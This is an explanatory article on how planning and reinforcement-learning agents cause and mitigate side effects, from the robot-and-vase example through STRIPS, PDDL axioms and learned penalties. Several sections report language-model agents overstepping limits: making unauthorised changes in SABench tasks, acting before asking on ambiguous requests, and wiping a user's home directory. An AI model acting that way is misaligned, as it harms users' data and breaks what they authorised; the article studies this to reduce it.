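# Side effects of planned actions and how agents can plan to mitigate them

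## What side effects are and what an agent can do about them

A side effect of a plan is a change that results from carrying out the plan but is not part of its goal. For example, someone who opens a window for fresh air also lets in street noise. Side effects matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because an automated agent works towards its given goal and may ignore everything else. The research comes mainly from automated planning, in which a program works out in advance a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The problem has since become a practical one because agents built on large language models send email, edit files and run commands on people's own computers.

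### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Later papers have often repeated this example.

A state describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the agent's model allows. For example, the box is on the left, the vase is whole, and the door is closed. Each of these statements is a fluent, a statement about the world that can change between true and false. An action, such as pushing the box one metre forward, takes the world from one state to another. A goal is a condition on the final state, here "the box is on the right". Many states meet that condition, including some in which the vase is broken. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to any state that meets the goal. In symbols, let s₀ be the starting state, G the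 set of states that meet the goal, and δ(s₀, π) the state that results from carrying out the sequence π. Then π is a plan exactly when δ(s₀, π) belongs to G, whether or not π breaks the vase.

A fixed sequence of actions works when every action does exactly what the model predicts. If the box may slip, the agent needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. The usual model for such cases is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A good policy has a high expected total reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent typically starts without knowing the probabilities and improves its policy by trial and error.

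Suppose the robot receives 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step. The path through the vase takes four steps and the path around it takes six, so going through earns 6 points, going around earns 4, and the best policy breaks the vase. A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the vase would reverse the choice, but a designer will add one only if they have thought of the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room holds many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that it may not be feasible to list and penalise every possible disruption.

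### What counts as a side effect

The definition at the head of this section follows *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), which counts any change that results from the plan and is not explicitly part of the goal. Read strictly, if the goal is only for the box to be on the right, even its no longer being on the left is a side effect.

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect more narrowly on the podcast AXRP, as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. If every route across the room runs through the vase, breaking it is necessary, so only the wider definition counts it as a side effect. The wider definition seems better for studying mitigation, since unavoidable damage is what an agent most needs to repair or make up for. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge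 of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) also counts unavoidable side effects. Its example is a self-driving car that will splash pedestrians because every road to its destination has puddles.

Neither definition determines whether a change is bad. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that still has a screwdriver when it finishes its task, which may help with the robot's next job but hinder everyone else who needs the screwdriver. A side effect is negative if someone it affects has reason to object to it, so this depends on people as well as on the physical change. Krakovna doubted on AXRP that any useful measure of side effects could do without information about human preferences, and cited the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special in some way.

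Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want and a disturbance tends to move the world away from that state. They accept that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Their argument supports general caution, but an agent cannot use it to determine whether a particular change is harmful.

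Some recent work instead classifies changes by whether the user authorised them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks for language-model agents. For each task, the designers listed the changes the user had authorised, and they count every other change as "collateral damage", apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping. An agent that answers a customer's email and also comments on a linked internal ticket has caused collateral damage, even if colleagues find the comment helpful. A program can check permission much more easily than harm, but the resulting figures measure only how often agents overstep, not how much damage they do.

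### Where the harm comes from

Harm can arise because the goal leaves out something people care about, because the agent's model leaves out the effect, or because someone foresees the effect and goes ahead anyway. These causes need different fixes.

The broken vase results from an incomplete goal. The robot's model may include the vase and correctly predict that it will break, but the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption. Better predictions would not solve this problem, so the designer has to change the objective.

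An agent with an incomplete model may fail to predict a harm, and then it cannot weigh that harm when planning. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Its goal of a clean floor was the right one. Software agents make similar mistakes. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had accidentally wiped a user's whole home directory in a handful of cases.

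Some cases fit either description. Saisubramanian and colleagues trace the splashed pedestrians to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for splashing being undesirable. One could equally blame an objective that rewards only a short travel time. In practice, the answer depends on whether the model predicts the splash. If it does, a penalty for wetting pedestrians will change the car's behaviour. If the model tracks only the car's position and speed, the penalty will have no effect until someone adds the splash to the model.

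It is sometimes reasonable to accept a harm one foresees. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, observe that making an omelette requires breaking eggs and that the question is how many. Users may likewise keep a system whose side effects they know to be unavoidable. But it matters who accepts the harm. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models in September 2026, Anthropic used "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. When an agent knowingly accepts a loss that falls on other people, a more detailed model of its actions' effects will not help much. Its designers have to decide which losses it may accept on its own and which it must bring to a person.

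### Accept, avoid, mitigate, ask or refuse

An agent that has predicted a side effect can respond in one of five ways, and an example from Weld and Etzioni illustrates all of them. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent finds that it could do this by deleting a paper's files, which have no backup.

The agent can accept the loss and delete the paper, avoid the loss by deleting something worthless instead, or mitigate it by copying the paper to tape before deleting it from the disk. It can also ask the user, or refuse and leave the disk as it is. Weld and Etzioni want the agent to refuse if deleting valuable files is the only way to obey.

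The best option depends on the case. Acceptance is right for trivial effects, since an agent that refused to disturb any dust could never move a box. Avoidance works well when another route is nearly as good, but fails when every route has the same problem, as when all the roads have puddles. Mitigation lets the agent keep the best action for its goal, but the extra steps take time, may fail, and can have side effects of their own. Refusal prevents the side effect but leaves the task undone, so the paper is safe but the user's disk is still full.

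An agent can ask a person who knows what the files are worth, though this takes up that person's attention. Language-model agents appear to ask too rarely. SABench contains 45 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an order to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when two of Alice's messages have that subject. All 11 models had standing instructions to ask a short question in such cases instead of guessing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that they still made a change before asking in 38.8 per cent of these runs. The rate ranged from 20.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2.

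Mitigation, in the narrow sense, is a step an agent takes to prevent, reduce, reverse or make up for a side effect of another step. The robot mitigates if it lifts the vase onto a shelf before pushing the box, or if it mops up the water afterwards. If the vase shatters, the robot cannot restore it, but ordering a new one may make up for the loss. Going around the vase is avoidance, because the robot chooses a different action and the side effect never occurs.

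Much of the literature does not distinguish avoiding side effects from mitigating them in the narrow sense. Weld and Etzioni use "evasion" for backing up a file before deleting it, which is mitigation in the narrow sense. Klassen and colleagues use "avoid" in their title, but their main example includes cleaning up. In it, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily square. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it puts three of the animals' possible goals out of reach, but only one if it also cleans some of the squares.

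Saisubramanian and colleagues, by contrast, review "approaches to mitigate" negative side effects. Most of these approaches change the agent's model or policy so that the effect occurs less often. They also write that some unavoidable side effects cannot be mitigated, which makes sense only if mitigating means avoiding. The developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how people who build AI agents handle risk, use the word even more broadly. Of the 35 developers, 8 restricted which tools an agent could reach or how it could use them, and 14 added checks on whether it had done its task correctly. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), mitigation means what an agent does after the harm has happened. An agent reported to have succeeded at "mitigation" may therefore only have chosen another route, which is no evidence that it can repair harm.

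### From tidy planners to agents on real computers

In a 1994 paper subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni called for planners that would refuse to cause certain harms and would clean up after themselves, and they described a planning method that did both. Planning researchers seem to have largely neglected the problem of incomplete goals in the years that followed. Klassen and colleagues suggest this was because people usually wrote planning models by hand for a single task, often without the symbols needed to express a side effect. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the question to reinforcement learning as one of five research problems about accidents, and proposed penalising an agent for changing its environment. Researchers then developed impact measures, which are penalties for how far an agent's behaviour changes the world or what can still be done in it. *AI Safety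 Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a grid puzzle to test for side effects, in which the shortest path pushes a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, passes that kind of test by comparing the states that remain reachable after the agent acts with those that would be reachable had it done nothing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, in particular because they require an agent to observe states that nobody can fully observe in an open-ended setting.

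Language-model agents also cause side effects, and newer models have not always caused fewer. In February 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warned that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI had trained that model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions in coding tasks that the user had not asked for, though at low absolute rates. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. SABench, from October, tested somewhat older models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made unauthorised changes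 in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of the second figure comes from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met; on the 156 clear requests it falls to 4.1 per cent. A model's success rate was a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6 and 88.1 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

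## Writing an action's full effects into a planning model

An agent can weigh a side effect only if its model includes it. In automated planning, people have usually written that model by hand, one action at a time, in one of a few related notations. The notation determines which effects designers can express and how much work each one takes, so it influences which side effects they leave out.

### Add lists and delete lists

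The simplest notation comes from a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described each action by a precondition, which must hold before the agent can act, and two lists. The add list holds the statements that the action makes true. The delete list holds those that stop being true, or that the designer can no longer be sure of. Later planners dropped this allowance for doubt. They represent a state as the set of fluents that are true in it and treat every other fluent as false. Klassen and colleagues write the resulting rule as

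δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), provided that Pre(a) ⊆ s.

To find the next state, the planner takes the current set s, removes everything on the action's delete list, and adds everything on its add list. If a precondition is missing from s, the agent cannot carry out the action.

When the software agent has to free disk space, the true fluents at the start are on-disk(paper) and on-disk(log). The action delete(paper) has on-disk(paper) as its precondition, space-free on its add list and on-disk(paper) on its delete list. After the action, the true fluents are on-disk(log) and space-free.

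Neither list marks the free space as the purpose of the action or the missing paper as a side effect. If the user had wanted to get rid of a confidential paper, the lists would be the same and the free space would be the side effect. Leaving the purpose unmarked lets a designer write an action once and reuse it for any goal, but it also makes it easy to leave out an effect. If the designer thinks only about disk space and forgets the delete list, the plan still reaches the goal, but in the model the paper is still on the disk.

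### What an action leaves alone

In logic, a description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same, a difficulty that the two lists hide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains this with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The two rules do not imply that the object is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. The frame problem is how to state what does not change without writing out all of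 these statements.

STRIPS avoids the problem with a convention that anything an action's lists do not mention stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this rule because Cordell Green's earlier system needed a special statement that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove this again after every move. Logicians have since found ways to express the same default in logic, and the encyclopedia calls the technical problem more or less solved.

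Under this convention, if the designer forgets a side effect, the model definitely predicts that it won't happen. The encyclopedia describes a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates only its record of the cup and the cupboard. If the cup held a spoon, the robot's record of the spoon is now wrong. The robot had no reason to check for a spoon, because its goal didn't involve one.

### Conditional effects

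In STRIPS, an action has the same effects every time. Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), from the late 1980s, let an effect depend on the state in which the agent acts. For example, deleting a file frees its full size if the file is uncompressed and less if it is compressed. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the common standard among planning researchers since 1998, includes ADL's conditional effects, written with the keyword "when".

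PDDL can also apply an effect to every object that meets a condition. "Empty the folder" can then be a single action with the effect that, for every file f, if f is in the folder, f is no longer on the disk. Plain STRIPS would need a separate version of the action for each possible set of contents. This matters for side effects because the effect applies even to files that the user hasn't mentioned and that don't appear in the goal.

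An agent can also use a condition to prevent an effect. If a file disappears only when it is in the folder, the agent can move it out first. Weld and Etzioni's planner searches for such conditions and tries to make them false before the action.

### Effects that follow from other effects

An action's direct effects often cause further effects. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) imagines someone flipping a switch to turn off a light. A person in the now dark room walks into a chair, which falls into a television set, and the set implodes and sets off the fire alarm. The ramification problem is how to account for such indirect effects without listing them all in the action's description.

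Weld and Etzioni required each action's description to list every change the action makes, and banned general rules about how fluents depend on each other. They called this unpalatable but standard. It leads to redundancy even in a world of toy blocks. The description of an action that moves block A off block B must include both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear, although the second follows from the first.

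Thielscher shows how quickly the number of rules can grow. Suppose one switch belongs to n circuits, and each circuit has a second switch and a bulb that lights only when both switches are closed. To describe flipping the shared switch with STRIPS-style rules, the designer needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, one for each combination of switch positions, or 2,048 for ten circuits. With conditional effects, the designer needs only one or two per bulb, such as "when the other switch is closed, the bulb lights". But conditional effects do not remove Thielscher's second objection, that a single newly discovered dependency may force the designer to revise every action.

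The alternative is to write down the dependency once and have the program derive the consequences. A plain logical statement is not enough. Consider a circuit with one bulb, which is lit exactly when both switches are closed. If the second switch is closed and the agent closes the first, this statement holds if the bulb lights, but it also holds if the second switch springs open and the bulb stays dark. McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, likewise argue that statements true in every possible state do not carry enough information to determine indirect effects. Thielscher therefore adds a direction by specifying that closing the first switch causes the bulb to light if the second is closed. The program first applies an action's direct effects, then applies such causal rules until the state is consistent.

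PDDL has a simpler device, the axiom. It defines one fluent in terms of others, as in

lit ← closed(switch1) ∧ closed(switch2).

After each action, the planner sets all the fluents defined by axioms to false, then applies the axioms until nothing new follows. An axiom works only from right to left, so it can never change a switch's position. This method requires that no action directly change a fluent that an axiom defines. Thielscher's example of two switches joined by a spring, so that closing either one opens the other, breaks this rule because each switch would have to be both directly changed by an action and defined by an axiom. The designer has to list the second switch's change by hand.

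Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005), in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, proved that any translation of axioms into ordinary effects makes either the domain description or the shortest plan exponentially longer in the worst case. Some researchers had thought such translations would let planners do without axioms. One of the paper's examples is an electricity network, where opening one switch can cut off lines far away. Finding which lines still have power requires following every path through the network. An axiom that refers to itself can express this, but there is no natural way to express it in the effects of a single action. In the paper's experiments, a planner with simple built-in support for axioms clearly outperformed the same planner working on translated problems.

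According to *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic* (Grundke and Röger, 2025), a 2003 version of PDDL dropped axioms because their meaning was unclear, and the next version restored them. The current standard still includes them but lets an axiom negate only fluents that actions set directly. Grundke and Röger proved that this restriction does not reduce what axioms can express, and give a method for rewriting axioms that break it.

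For an agent with a dozen tools and few knock-on effects, listing every effect by hand is probably better, because a reviewer can find all the consequences of an action in one place. Axioms are worth the extra work when many actions share a consequence. Suppose a company starts to synchronise a folder, so that removing a file from one computer also removes it from colleagues' computers. A designer who lists effects by hand has to amend every action that can remove a file, such as delete, move and overwrite, and may miss one. With axioms, the designer only has to add one line, colleagues-have(f) ← shared(f) ∧ on-disk(f). Both methods require the designer to foresee the effect on colleagues.

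### Chance, delay and outside events

Actions can also have uncertain results. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) extended PDDL with effects that occur with a stated probability. In one of its examples, one of two packages contains a bomb, and the agent can defuse it by dunking the package in a toilet. Each dunking has a 0.05 chance of clogging the toilet. If the agent dunks both packages because it does not know which one holds the bomb, the chance that the toilet still works afterward is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

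A planner can translate such a description into the transition function of an MDP, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If the agent dunks the package containing the bomb, the bomb becomes harmless, and T assigns probability 0.95 to the state in which the toilet works and 0.05 to the state in which it is clogged. As in STRIPS, the function covers both wanted and unwanted results. The clog matters only because the goal in this example explicitly requires the toilet to be unclogged.

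A designer must also decide when an effect happens. Thielscher suggests that one step of the model should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to act again. In the story of the switch, the step would end while the chair is falling, because a person could still catch it. If the model puts the flipped switch and the fire alarm in the same step, no plan can interrupt the chain between them.

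Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. *Extending PDDL to model stochastic decision processes* (Younes, 2003) proposed a version of PDDL with outside events and delayed effects. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes PDDL+, which adds events and processes. An event, such as daybreak, is a sudden change that occurs as soon as its conditions hold. A process changes a quantity continuously for as long as its conditions hold. The paper's main example is a solar-powered Mars lander whose battery drains whenever its instruments need more power than the panels supply. If the charge is too low by nightfall, the lander cannot run the heater that protects it from the cold.

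Either the agent or the outside world can start and stop a process, and a plan may reach its goal while a process is still running. If a robot opens a tap to fill a kettle, it reaches the goal when the kettle is full, but the water keeps running. A planner that checks only the state at that moment will miss the flood that follows. A person reading the plan may miss it too, since PDDL+ plans list only the agent's actions. PDDL+ models are also harder to solve. Fox and Long point out that a program is guaranteed to determine whether a plan exists only for restricted kinds of model.

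### The disk example in full

Suppose the disk is 95 per cent full and the user wants it below 90. The paper takes up 8 percentage points of the disk and an old log file takes up 4. Neither file is compressed or backed up. Compression halves a file's size. The model has three fluents for each file f, on-disk(f), compressed(f) and backed-up(f), and two numbers, disk use and free tape.

| Action | Must hold first | Becomes true | Becomes false | Change in numbers |
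|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete(f) | on-disk(f) | nothing | on-disk(f), compressed(f) | disk use falls by the size of f, or by half of it when compressed(f) holds |
| compress(f) | on-disk(f), not compressed(f) | compressed(f) | nothing | disk use falls by half the size of f |
| archive(f) | on-disk(f), enough free tape | backed-up(f) | nothing | free tape falls by the space f takes up |

Two axioms add the consequences that people care about:

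openable(f) ← on-disk(f) ∧ ¬compressed(f)

lost(f) ← ¬on-disk(f) ∧ ¬backed-up(f)

The first means that a program can open the file directly, and the second means that no copy is left. Both negate only fluents that actions set directly, so they meet the restriction in the PDDL standard.

The table below shows four of the plans that reach the goal. The last column gives their side effects in a model that lacks the fluent backed-up and so cannot define lost.

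| Plan | Final disk use | Side effects in the full model | Side effects without "backed up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete(paper) | 87% | paper lost | paper no longer on disk |
| archive(paper), delete(paper) | 87% | paper no longer on disk but safe on tape; less free tape | paper no longer on disk; less free tape |
| compress(paper), compress(log) | 89% | neither file opens directly | neither file opens directly |
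| delete(log), compress(paper) | 87% | log lost; paper does not open directly | log no longer on disk; paper does not open directly |

Without the fluent, the model doesn't distinguish permanently losing the paper from moving it to tape. It still records the inconvenience of compressed files, so a planner that counts side effects may give that inconvenience as much weight as the loss of the paper. Archiving before deletion takes one more step and uses up tape, with no recorded benefit, so a planner that minimises steps or changes would choose plain deletion.

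If the model doesn't record whether a file is on tape, the designer also can't state the right rule. Weld and Etzioni's rule for this case forbids the agent to bring about a state in which a file is neither on disk nor on tape. Without the tape information, the designer can only forbid deletion altogether, which would also stop the agent from deleting the disk copies of files that are safely on tape.

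Even the full model assumes that only the agent changes anything. Suppose the agent archives the paper at noon, the user works on it until three, and the agent deletes it at four. Under the STRIPS convention, backed-up(paper) is still true, so the paper does not count as lost in the model, even though three hours of work are gone. To fix this, the designer has to add an outside event that makes backed-up false for a file whenever the user saves it.

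### Simplified models that drop outcomes

Designers sometimes leave a known outcome out of the model to save computing time. The number of states in an MDP can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so planners often use a reduced model that keeps only some of each action's possible outcomes. At the extreme, the planner keeps one outcome per action and makes a new plan whenever something else happens. A planner of this kind won the probabilistic contest in 2004. Younes and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the large share of problems that were ordinary planning puzzles with some randomness added.

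Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot on a pavement that has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 0.02 chance when it moves slowly. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out sliding, so moving fast looks as safe as moving slowly. If the robot then slides, it has no planned action for being in the street and has to stop there to work one out. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use "negative side effect" much more narrowly than usual, to mean that the agent has to replan, as the robot does here, in a state that a person has marked as unsafe for it.

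One remedy is for the planner to model every outcome of an action near unsafe states and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. It takes random walks through the problem to estimate how likely each state is to lead to an unsafe one, and it uses the full model where that estimate is at least 0.25. The full model has to cover the states before the unsafe one, because a robot already in the street can no longer choose to slow down.

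Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method on 16 problems about charging electric cars, driving round a racetrack and sailing. With one outcome per action, the agent reached unsafe states without a plan an average of 10 to 53 times, depending on the problem. With the mixed model, the averages ranged from 0 to 17, and were 0 on all four charging problems. Solving the mixed model took between 21 and almost 100 per cent less time than solving the full one. On two racetrack problems, however, a model that kept two outcomes for every action led the agent into fewer of these states than the mixed model did.

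These results suggest that a designer can leave out most of the unlikely outcomes with little loss of safety, as long as the dangerous ones stay in the model. But the method depends on a person to describe the unsafe states, so it can restore only outcomes that someone already knows are dangerous, such as sliding into the street.

### Models learned from data

A program can also learn a planning model from data. In their 2022 position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that this could make side effects both more common and easier to detect.

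When one person writes the model and the goal together, the two usually match. Someone who describes by hand what happens when a robot drives into things is likely to think of the vase. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may never consider the vase, or may not know that the model has a fluent for it. They may also misunderstand a fluent, for example by assuming that "small" covers objects that are classed as large in the model. Untrained users may expect the planner to fill in obvious conditions, such as not hurting anyone, and may expect this even more if software turns ordinary sentences into planning goals. The learned model can also be wrong and represent a real side effect as impossible.

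On the other hand, a general-purpose learned model may have a very large vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes whether each file has a backup, a planner can detect that a plan destroys the only copy of a file, even if the user never mentioned backups. In the simplest case, the planner counts the fluents each plan changes and prefers plans that change fewer.

The second effect is less certain than the first. It requires a learning method that keeps fluents irrelevant to the task, and a method that learns from camera images may well leave out the vase if the training tasks never involve it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise therefore call for methods that learn more of an action's effects than one particular objective needs. They report no experiments with learned models, and the examples in their earlier work all used models written by hand to include the relevant fluents. Feedback from people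 can add some missing effects to the model later, but often only after the agent has caused them.

### A language model's own predictions

Agents built on large language models usually have no add lists or transition functions. Such an agent predicts a command's effects from its training and from whatever it has read during the task. An advantage over a hand-written model is that nobody has to decide in advance that "backed up" is a fluent. The agent can consider any consequence it can put into words, including the colleagues' copies and the three hours of new work.

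A language model may still fail to consider an action's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the technical frame problem from the broader problem of how a system can pick out the relevant consequences from everything it knows. Whether neural networks face the broader problem in the same form is disputed, but a practical version remains. A reviewer can check a delete list line by line, but if a language model names four consequences of a command, the reviewer cannot tell from the answer whether there is a fifth.

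General knowledge is also not enough, because an agent may know that deleting a file without a backup is permanent but not know whether a particular file has one. Sometimes the agent can check, for instance by listing what is on the backup tape before it deletes anything.

The 2026 results are only indirect evidence of how well language models predict consequences, because they record what agents did, not what the agents expected. In SABench, agents that met the goal of a clear request rarely made unauthorised changes, which would be hard to do without a fair idea of what their tools do. But calendar and email tools have relatively few effects. The cases of wiped home directories suggest that commands acting on whole folders are riskier.

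None of these results shows whether an agent failed to foresee a change or foresaw it and went ahead. A tester could find out by asking the agent, before it acts, to list every change it expects, and then comparing the list with what changed.

For now, a language model seems more useful for suggesting effects a designer has missed than as the only model of what an action does. For deletions, payments and messages, where one wrong prediction can do serious harm, the designer can still write out the effects by hand or label each tool according to whether its calls can be undone. The agent can also try a command on a copy of the folder first to see which files it removes, though this does not show who was relying on them.

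## Finding the side effects that the model leaves out

When an agent's model leaves out a side effect, the agent has to learn about it from outside the model, for example from a person who objects to one of the agent's actions or a test that fails afterwards. The agent then has to work out which action caused the side effect and where else it could happen.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its designer modelled everything that affects how long this takes but left out the rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it. The paper uses "negative side effect" only for harms that are missing from the model, and "mitigation" mostly to mean avoiding those harms.

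The method has three steps:

1. The agent collects feedback on particular actions in particular states, such as pushing the box while on the rug.
2. It trains a statistical model on this feedback to predict the penalty for actions and states that nobody has commented on.
3. It makes a new plan, with the original task as its first objective and a low predicted penalty as its second.

Because of the second step, people don't have to comment on every square of the floor. In the experiments, the only facts about a state that the statistical model used were whether the robot was pushing the box and what kind of surface it was on. A complaint about one square of rug therefore carried over to all the other squares of rug.

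The new model keeps the old model's states, actions, transition probabilities and task reward R₁, and adds a learned penalty function R_N(s, a). Because the two functions stay separate, bad feedback cannot corrupt the part of the model that already works. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a dirty rug, as they would if they combined time and dirt into a single score.

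If the task always came first, the penalty could only break ties between equally fast routes. The method therefore allows a slack δ, the most task reward that the agent may give up in order to reduce harm. Let V₁*(s₀) be the highest expected task reward from the starting state s₀, and V₁^π(s₀) the expected task reward under policy π. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that satisfy

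V₁*(s₀) − V₁^π(s₀) ≤ δ.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, and each push over the rug carries a penalty of 5. The straight route takes 10 steps, three of them on the rug, for a penalty of 15. A 12-step route crosses one corner of the rug, for a penalty of 5, and a 14-step route avoids it. With no slack, the robot goes straight across. With a slack of 2 it crosses the corner, and with a slack of 4 it leaves the rug clean.

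In a large problem the planner cannot compare whole routes like this, so it applies the slack one choice at a time. Let Q₁(s, a) be the expected task reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then does as well as it can on the task. The actions still open to it when it turns to the penalty are

A₂(s) = {a : maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ}.

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with every step into the future. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total loss over all steps within δ, but it also makes the rule strict. With γ = 0.95, as in the experiments, each action may use only a twentieth of the slack δ, so the rule can exclude a detour that stays within δ overall but uses most of it in one step.

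### How much slack to allow

Once the agent knows which actions do harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids harm entirely. It solves the task twice, the second time without any of the harmful actions, and takes the difference:

δ = |V₁*(s₀) − V̂₁*(s₀)|,

where V̂₁*(s₀) is the highest expected task reward without those actions. In the rug example this is 14 − 10 = 4. If the rug covers the whole floor, no route is left, the calculation returns infinity, and a person has to choose the slack. For test problems of this kind Saisubramanian and colleagues set it at 15 per cent of the expected cost of the task, because the calculated slack in the other problems was usually below that.

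The calculation does not determine whether avoiding the harm is worth doing the task less well. If going around the rug took ten times as long, the user might well prefer some dirt on it. The agent also uses as much of the slack as it needs to reduce the penalty even slightly. As an extension, the paper suggests showing the user the results for several values of δ. The user can then make a better choice than if they had to name a number in advance.

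Putting the task first makes sense when the side effect is a dirty rug, but not when it is an injured person. The paper limits the method to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and notes that the order of the objectives may have to change for safety-critical harms.

### What each kind of feedback teaches

The agent can obtain feedback in several ways, which differ in how much they ask of people and in the mistakes they lead to.

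| Feedback | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions and states | people can rarely give an exact number |
| Strict approval | a yes or no for randomly chosen actions, with "no" for any harm | mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | a yes or no, with "no" only for severe harm | mild harm looks harmless |
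| Corrections | a better action whenever a watching person stops the agent | someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | complete examples of a person doing the task | no information about states the person never visits |
| Exploration | the penalty that follows when the agent tries an action | outside a simulator, the agent does real harm while learning |

From approvals, corrections and demonstrations, the agent learns only whether an action is acceptable. It gives acceptable actions a penalty of zero and all others the same fixed penalty. In the experiments, this was the largest penalty in the problem.

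Corrections and demonstrations also lead the agent to treat harmless actions as harmful. When a person corrects it, the agent assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable. When a demonstration differs from its own plan, it assumes that its plan does harm. If the person walks to the left of a table and the robot would have gone to the right, the robot learns to avoid the right side, though both routes may be harmless.

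The paper tested the feedback on two simulated tasks, each with five layouts of 15 by 15 squares. In the first, the robot pushed a box over surfaces that carried a penalty of 10, 5 or 0. In the second, a car could drive fast at a cost of 1 per move or slowly at a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby.

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty after 500 samples, while lenient approval did not remove the mild harms. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them did not always help. When the robot could not avoid harm altogether, strict approval did worse than before, because the robot had not learned from it which surface was less harmful. The effect on the task itself was small in both domains.

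Exploration worked better than its limited coverage would suggest, because the agent mostly visits states near its usual route, which is where it most needs to know about harm. However, the agents explored in a simulator, and someone who already knew about the side effects had to program the penalties into it. An agent therefore can't learn about side effects that its designers missed by exploring in a simulator.

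Corrections are probably the best choice for a robot that someone already supervises in its first days, since the person sees the actions in context and doesn't have to quantify the harm. The results are based on the assumption that feedback is prompt and accurate, but real people are slower and make mistakes.

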